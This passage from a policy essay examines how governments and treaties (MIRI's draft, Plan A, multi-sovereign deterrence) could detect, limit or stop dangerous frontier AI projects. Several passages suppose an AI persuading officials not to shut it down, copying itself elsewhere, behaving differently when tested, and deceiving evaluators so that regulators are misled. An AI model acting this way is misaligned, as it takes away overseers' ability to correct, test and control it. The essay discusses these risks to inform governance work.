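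The US government caused some of that delay. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported that Anthropic told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos. If the Commission demanded access to an in-house model and the US government forbade it, the company would probably obey the US government, which could prosecute its managers, and accept a European fine. The EU might then face the tariffs that Trump has threatened over its digital fines.

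The American government has more ways to find out. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models and often with safeguards reduced. The government has also intervened, in discussions that stayed secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

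Export controls can affect work inside a company. The order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. A similar order could badly disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers, although its American staff could keep working.

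Anthropic received that order at 5:21 pm and announced the same day that it was switching off both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). It also said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in presenting events this way. If its account is accurate, the government used its fastest power on weak evidence, and a secret process gives outsiders little chance to catch such mistakes.

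NATO would know much less. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best-placed allied body, tested the original Mythos early but did not receive Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's source. Other allies could therefore hardly count on hearing about a model that the company had never announced.

China could not learn much about an in-house model from American products. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of training on models' outputs (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*), but companies can do this only with models they can access. Beijing would have to use spies or hackers to study a model that nobody outside the company could use. The same operation might also steal the company's methods. VandeHei reported that American intelligence officials feared this about the encryption work. Discovering the project might therefore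 help China join the race rather than stop it.

### A Chinese company is about to publish dangerous weights

Judging by Kimi K3, governments might have less than two weeks to act in the second case. The Chinese government could act in time if it knew about the danger. But WAM's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports that a 2025 paper in *Science* found that Chinese developers could put a model on GitHub or Hugging Face without filing anything with a regulator.

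China has begun to close that gap. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights. The rule would apply to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on any of several measures. Companies already have to register such exports while the ministries finish the rules, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

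By ChinaTalk's count, four released Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold by late October, but none had reached the compute threshold. A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by making its model slightly smaller. It was unclear whether publishing weights would count as an export, although the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. The draft exempts models that are already public, so a company might hurry to publish before the rules become final. Shivam (2026) explained in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website or app.

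Chinese companies have already become more careful. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' offensive hacking abilities. Alibaba's decision is the weakest evidence of the government's influence. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* reports that the company had kept a leading model closed months earlier, apparently for business reasons. Still, if a draft rule can change what Chinese companies release, an outright order would probably stop one dangerous model.

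The Commission could ban the model from the EU market, but that would not remove copies already online. It could try to have the model tested before publication. Beijing might then treat giving the weights to European testers as an export and refuse a licence, much as Washington delayed access to Mythos.

NATO's members could use the time to protect themselves. British and American testers could examine the model before publication, as they did with Kimi K3, and tell allied governments which flaws to repair first. This would help even if the danger turned out to be ordinary crime. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

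### A government runs a secret military project

In the third case, regulators don't know about the project, so any action depends on intelligence gathering to find it. A large project would need a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, together they would take about a month to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft rules.

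A patient government could do the same work with 10,000 chips in under ten months, using about 13 megawatts. The world has roughly 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, so one this size would be easy to overlook. Even the larger project might not show up on the public grid, because a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could power it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres with satellite images, suppliers' records and news reports. According to the paper, these methods would probably struggle to find a site that is well guarded or under water, so people who work on a hidden project may be the best source. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international body with powers of inspection, which would still depend mainly on intelligence from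 member states. The proposal also relies on whistleblowers, who might come forward out of fear of the technology.

Spies have found secret projects before inspectors did. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said their agencies had watched the site for years. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had learned of it only days before the announcement, in a letter from Iran. But intelligence services fail too. In May 1998 India surprised the CIA by testing nuclear weapons after hiding the preparations from American satellites.

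NATO's access to secret intelligence would give it an advantage over the EU, which has no spy service of its own, but only if the project belonged to a country outside the alliance. The allies could then compare evidence and warn that country's government, though a threat might make it speed up the project. If the project were American, the other allies might never hear of it, and the United States could veto any joint response. China's leaders would know about a Chinese military project and could stop it, but they would probably have approved it.

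Whoever runs the project, the home government has by far the most power to stop it, while foreign governments mostly have to bargain or threaten. Secrecy weakens a regulator sooner than an intelligence service, because the regulator relies on what developers report, while spies can look for what they leave out. The NSA example only partly supports this, since the companies themselves told the agency about their encryption work. But an intelligence service reports to its own government, which may want a dangerous project to continue because it hopes to win the race.

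### Can people govern what they cannot understand?

So far, the three cases rest on the assumption that officials who reached a developer in time would understand what they found. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) questions a similar assumption in theories of government, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. If they do, citizens can follow a government's reasons, judge its record and notice when it abuses its power.

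Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with authority over people in one limited field, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job, and asks whether it could pass six tests:

- Legitimacy requires that people have good reason to accept its authority, which usually means that they can assess the reasons for its decisions.
- Accountability requires that people can see what it does, make it justify itself and impose consequences.
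- Corrigibility requires that people can correct it or shut it down.
- Non-domination requires that people can contest and override its decisions. A ruler who could interfere at will fails this test even if he never does.
- Subsidiarity requires that it handle only problems that lower levels of government cannot, and that its role not keep growing.
- Resilience requires that the rest of the system keep working if it fails.

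Rost first applies the tests to existing institutions, where experts know more than their overseers but the gap is "bounded". Central bankers understand money better than most legislators do, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. His example for non-domination is the European Commission. Nobody elects it directly, but member states, the European Parliament and the courts can challenge it. Critics find these checks too weak.

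With a superintelligence, the gap would be "radical", meaning that overseers could no longer judge its work themselves. Rost finds that four of the six tests would then fail in ways that better technology alone would not fix. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, with independent reviewers enforcing the limits of the superintelligence's role (subsidiarity) and several AI systems checking one another (resilience). He thinks the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, would need new political theory. The remaining tests, accountability and corrigibility, depend more on technical progress, such as better tools for reading a model's reasoning.

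Rost also argues that some of these checks would fail together. A secretive central bank still has to answer to legislators who can judge its results. Openness, questioning and punishment all become less useful if nobody can judge the results.

One objection is that Rost assumes his conclusion by applying tests from democratic theory to a system he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, so the tests are not designed to fail everything. That is a fair defence of the tests, but he may still exaggerate how hard a superintelligence would be to understand. People can often check an answer they could not have found themselves, such as the solution to a difficult puzzle. Rost accepts that engineers might solve the problem if it is only a lack of tools for seeing how a model reasons.

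The EU, NATO and China would be governing developers, whereas Rost writes about an AI that governs people. He says the same problem arises for overseers of AI whenever the gap between them and the system grows faster than their tools for understanding it improve. At present the gap is mostly between officials and companies, and its size varies a good deal by institution. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency capable of thoroughly testing the best models. The EU's AI Office is short of experts who can do such testing, NATO would have to borrow them from its members, and China has not clearly made any agency responsible for it. Each could narrow the gap by hiring more engineers and getting better access to the models.

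With superintelligence, the larger gap in expertise would be between the system and everyone, including its developers, and no institution could close it by recruiting. Institutions that have to judge a company's safety case, as the AI Office does, would struggle most. A government that can shut down a data centre would be somewhat better off, because its officials would not need to understand a model to cut its power. But they would need to act before the system could persuade them not to or copy itself elsewhere. More regulators would help only if they used different evidence. If regulators in Brussels, London and Washington all relied on the same test, a model that deceived the testers would mislead all three.

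It is already difficult to test what AI models can do. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University concluded in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" for copying themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. In May 2026 the research group METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take an expert 17 hours, but warned that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours. Models are also increasingly able to tell a test from real use, so they could behave differently when tested. Medicines cannot do this, so regulators can approve some without fully knowing how they work, based on trials that show whether patients recover.

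These are mostly failures of measurement, which better tests could reduce. They matter now because governments want to base joint action on such measurements. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could bring states together when AI crosses agreed levels of capability. Bello objects that states cannot respond to a threshold unless they have defined it together and know that someone has crossed it. Until superintelligence exists, officials would at least enforce any limit against managers and engineers, whose motives they can understand.

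## Does everything depend on an agreement between the United States and China?

Nearly all the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, and only those two governments can order them to stop. Many people who want to limit superintelligence therefore think a limit could last only if both countries accepted it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but they have not agreed to limit what anyone may build.

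### Why a limit would need both countries

A country that stops developing advanced AI alone can expect others to overtake it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, gives rough estimates of how long catching up would take. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

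By these estimates, even an agreement between the United States and China would eventually fail if no other country joined. But the two would have a good chance of getting the rest to join, since few governments could withstand losing access to both American and Chinese technology and markets.

The United States could still act first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now makes forecasts about AI, argued for this in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks Washington should regulate American developers and then invite China to match the rules. Like ChinaTalk, he expects an American slowdown to slow China as well. But the American lead would still shrink, so acting first would give the two governments some months to negotiate but would not set a lasting limit.

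### Could other countries start without them?

Some people would rather begin with "middle powers", countries such as France, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea that have some influence over AI but do not lead it. One proposal is a coalition that would start with Europe's largest economies, or even just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and stay open to everyone. Its members would combine the leverage they have from supplying parts of the chip industry, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips. They could then bargain for access to frontier models, press for safer ones, and mediate between Washington and Beijing.

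The history of nuclear weapons gives this idea some support. In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began asking the United Nations to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish resolution calling for a treaty. But the treaty had to wait for the United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote most of the text, and countries could not sign it until 1968.

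Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty against landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still did a lot of good, because every country that gave up its mines made some places safer. A ban on superintelligence that left out the two countries most likely to build it would do much less good.

Middle powers could still draft an agreement and try out inspections on their own data centres, so that both would be ready if an accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing. That would be worth doing even if neither government showed interest at first.

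### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft agreement would ban superintelligence everywhere until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would set policy and decide by consensus. The Council could add other states that had great power or special leverage over AI. A technical body would do the daily work, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. The body's director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

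The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's plan for an international project. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the draft's limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. For a new run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

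To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. MIRI calculates that 16 chips working efficiently would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore do some training without oversight, but using it to break the ban would be slow.

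Inspectors would also check what the declared chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

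New chips would enter the same system straight from the factory. Plants that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy any. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, is a diplomatic problem because Beijing does not recognize it as a state. MIRI points out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites through an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

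The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. Each year, better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given capability to about a third. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer would need only 10^22 operations for what takes 10^24 today. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limits or stop the methods from improving. MIRI would ban work on more efficient training of general-purpose models and on better AI chips, while allowing narrower research, for example on medical diagnosis. It estimates that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

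### What would happen to a country that cheated?

If a government suspected a secret site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". If the Council approved the request by consensus, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory, which is a serious weakness because they are the countries most able to cheat. Each could still use spies and satellites to monitor the other, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious.

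Under the draft, governments would normally respond to a violation first with sanctions or visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other parties would promise not to retaliate if the attack was necessary and proportionate. These rules would also apply to countries that had never signed. MIRI hopes that stating the rules openly would deter cheating, but a government whose data centre had been bombed might not consider the attack proportionate, even if it had signed the agreement.

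A country could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. No treaty could force a nuclear power to do that. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb despite the threat of sanctions, and the United States or China would be far harder to punish.

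MIRI accepts that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. It thinks a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. That is plausible, but people living under an authoritarian government would have good reason to worry about both dangers.

The draft also became outdated quickly. In 2025 MIRI thought that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could focus on the training of new ones. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up the development of its successors, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use finished models, which MIRI expects to be harder and more intrusive.

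### Plan A

Kokotajlo and his colleagues want to delay superintelligence, but not ban it for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which they published in July 2026, tells a detailed story of how the United States and China might postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call this "Plan A" and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under Plan A, both governments would ban rapid self-improvement by AI. Companies would publish how they train their models and what research they do in their data centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Developers in several countries could then catch up with the leaders, so no single company or government would control all the best AI. Each government would regulate its own companies and let the other verify this, without a global regulator.

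*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by someone who helped write the plan, explains the checks. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and sales records would lead to most of the others. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, it would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

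The missing 1.5% would matter more to China than to the United States. The United States has about seven times as much compute, so hiding 1.5% of its chips would give it a secret stock equal to about a tenth of China's total, while the same share of China's chips would equal about 0.2% of the American total. Chinese negotiators might therefore insist on stricter searches than American negotiators would need.

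Plan A also sets a rough time limit. The project calculates that a cheat using only hidden chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The essay's author doubts that the agreement would last much longer anyway, since the nuclear deal with Iran broke down within a few years and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The two governments would therefore let their AI improve in step until the mid-2030s, then pause when it matched the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. Kokotajlo would continue the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. But if the work took twenty years, the pause would outlast the period in which the project thinks cheating would be harmless.

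A long pause would create another danger. Companies would keep adding chips, so if the agreement broke down, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute. Kokotajlo proposes making sure that each country could destroy the other's new data centres. Each might hold kill switches for the other's, or the United States might build its new ones in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. Canadians and Mongolians might object to hosting data centres that a superpower could attack.

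Plan A has political problems too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but not how they would make decisions. In MIRI's draft, the ban stays in place if Washington and Beijing disagree, but under Plan A they would have to agree each time they raised the limit on capability. A country that wanted to move faster might leave.

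Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the two sides could agree on terms. China would gain American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would least like to make. If the agreement preserved a large American lead, China would see it as containment. This seems right as long as each government mainly fears the other, but these objections would matter less if both came to fear losing control of their own AI, as the earlier race example showed. The project's own members put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe.

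Timing may be the harder problem. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If the monitoring technology takes two years to build, engineers would have to start now to finish by then.

### Multi-sovereign deterrence

MIRI's draft and Plan A require little trust between the United States and China, but everyone else would have to trust both. A third proposal, "multi-sovereign deterrence", would give many countries the power to stop a dangerous project. It builds on mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace.

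A new international organisation would move most frontier compute to a few secure sites and develop AI there for its members. It would at first be structured like the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours put two industries essential for war under a common authority. If about 30% of members thought a project was dangerous, they could shut it down with remote off switches. A government that no longer trusted the organisation could attack the data centres, which would be far from cities.

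France and Britain would try to start this by strengthening their nuclear forces and warning other countries, in deliberately vague terms, that some kinds of AI development would threaten their survival. If the warnings failed, they could impose trade restrictions, then launch cyberattacks, and eventually missile strikes. The proposal leaves open whether this would do more good than harm.

The off switches are a good answer to the fear that two superpowers would run the world between them. But the switches would work only on chips whose owners had installed them, so the United States and China would have to agree first. Without that agreement, the plan would rely on threats. A French threat to bomb American data centres would not be very credible, since the United States could do far more damage in return. The threat might also destroy NATO.

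The plan also assumes that other countries would have time to react. Its author expects France to see superintelligence coming, because French engineers work at the leading companies. The author thinks that even after AI matched human abilities, a leading country would need more than three to five years to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If a company kept its engineers quiet, or progress was faster, France might find out too late. The Coal and Steel Community took 27 months to get from a French proposal to working institutions, even though all its members wanted it.

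### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have put very little in writing. President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements each side published afterwards. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, and China's State Council said it would take place in November.

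The American and Chinese statements differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to use that term. China used only "AI" in its statement. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, so the name does not show that either government has agreed to discuss systems far more capable than people.

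The incident channel could be useful, for example if an American AI agent broke into Chinese computers and Beijing mistook it for an attack. But InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date, and that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. When Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, they specified the equipment and cable routes, and the line was working by the end of August. Even a working line helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

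Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That remark states what Xi wanted and does not mention the armed forces.

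Bessent's account is also imprecise. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first refers to "any military decisions" and then says that no major operation should begin without a person involved. Under the second version, an officer could approve an attack and leave AI to choose all the targets. Xi and President Joe Biden had been clearer on a narrower point in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in writing.

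A promise about military decisions is also especially hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) identifies workable ways to verify some AI agreements but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they cannot easily tell whether an officer thought about a machine's advice before accepting it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

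Neither leader has called for a limit on AI capability. Before the September summit Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before they met there, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead.

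The Korea Times thought the promised November exchange probably meant the leaders' meeting, so it may not have involved separate talks between experts. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that the leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A written list of the incidents that each side must report would be a modest result, but it would be the first commitment between the two countries that either could be caught breaking.

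### What nuclear treaties achieved

MIRI took much of its draft from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to get them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the spread by giving governments some confidence that their neighbours were not building bombs. South Africa dismantled its own before joining the treaty in 1991. American protection also persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan to do without nuclear weapons.

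The treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed it, from building nuclear weapons. Iraq signed it but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty also did not stop the main arms race. The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature, and about 70,000 in 1986.

China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The treaty was still useful without China because one more nuclear power, though dangerous, did not make other countries' restraint pointless. MIRI thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone. On that view, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed. People who expect superintelligence to be easier to control could accept a less complete treaty.

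The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Vietnam War because both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. The United States and China could find a similar common interest in keeping dangerous AI models from terrorists and smaller states. An agreement to do this is probably the easiest one for them to reach, but it would not slow the AI race between them.

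AI also differs from nuclear weapons in the danger it poses to the country that owns it. Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owner, and that a president could hardly use them to become a dictator. Either could happen with a superintelligence. A government that believes this danger is real therefore has more reason to limit its own AI than it ever had to limit its own warheads.

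Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting nuclear programs in some ways and easier in others. A thief can copy model weights, which is impossible with enriched uranium, and better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a cheat would need. But the chips come from very few factories. Pakistan and Iran built their own centrifuges to enrich uranium secretly, whereas even China has struggled to make enough advanced chips.

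### The EU as evaluator, supplier and convenor

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need tests that both governments trusted. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations advisory group, notes that the EU, the United States and China all ask developers to report on their own systems, and warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. The EU has some experience with such checks. European inspectors have monitored civil nuclear material in member states for more than sixty years, and they share the work with the IAEA.

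The AI Office is short-staffed and much weaker than the nuclear inspectorate. China might regard it as part of the West, and Washington might not want a regulator that fines American companies to inspect them as well. The Office would do better to start with data centres in Europe. If it could show there that inspectors can detect a forbidden training run without learning a company's secrets, both superpowers would have less reason to refuse inspections at home.

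Any plan to track new chips would need the cooperation of ASML, and therefore of the Dutch government. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council would have to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment, so the United States and China would decide what a Dutch company could sell. The Dutch have just rejected an American attempt to dictate ASML's exports, and they would probably refuse this too unless they got something in return. A seat on the Council would be a reasonable offer, and the draft allows one for countries with special leverage.

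The EU's best work as a convenor was on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Its foreign policy chiefs coordinated two years of talks between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China. When Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, European governments could not save it. They set up a payment system to keep trade with Iran going, but most large companies left anyway because they feared American sanctions. The EU could likewise help draft an AI agreement, as several of its ministers hope to do, but it could not make the United States or China stay in it.

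### NATO as a source of intelligence and compliance

NATO's members could compare evidence of secret projects, but they might not want to give it to an international body. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would pass everything it received to both the United States and China. An ally that reported a hidden Chinese data centre would therefore tell Beijing what Western spies knew. The allies would probably keep their best evidence to themselves and use it to decide whether to ask for an inspection.

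If the United States accepted limits, NATO could help bring its other members into the agreement. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are outside NATO and matter more to the chip supply than most NATO members do.

The closest precedent for compliance by allies is CoCom, a committee through which Western countries and Japan restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It slowed Soviet access to advanced computers, but companies sometimes broke the rules. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, and Western governments took years to find out. A country's membership in an alliance would therefore not be enough to stop its companies from hiding profitable sales.

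### WAICO and countries outside both groups

WAICO could help China bring in countries that would distrust a treaty promoted by Washington. Its members could adopt a common register of large chip clusters and train officials to inspect them. Many would want something in return, such as access to models. Both MIRI's draft and Plan A offer such benefits, but Plan A would give other countries almost no voting power, which would be hard to reconcile with China's promise of sovereign equality.

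A chip register would be most useful in members with large data centres, such as Malaysia, but many other members have few advanced chips. WAICO would also need new powers to check the entries.

Some important countries belong to neither NATO nor WAICO. India has a large technology industry, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the money and energy for very large data centres. Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate with them directly. The United States could make inspections a condition of selling them chips, which would work as long as China could not supply them with enough of its own.
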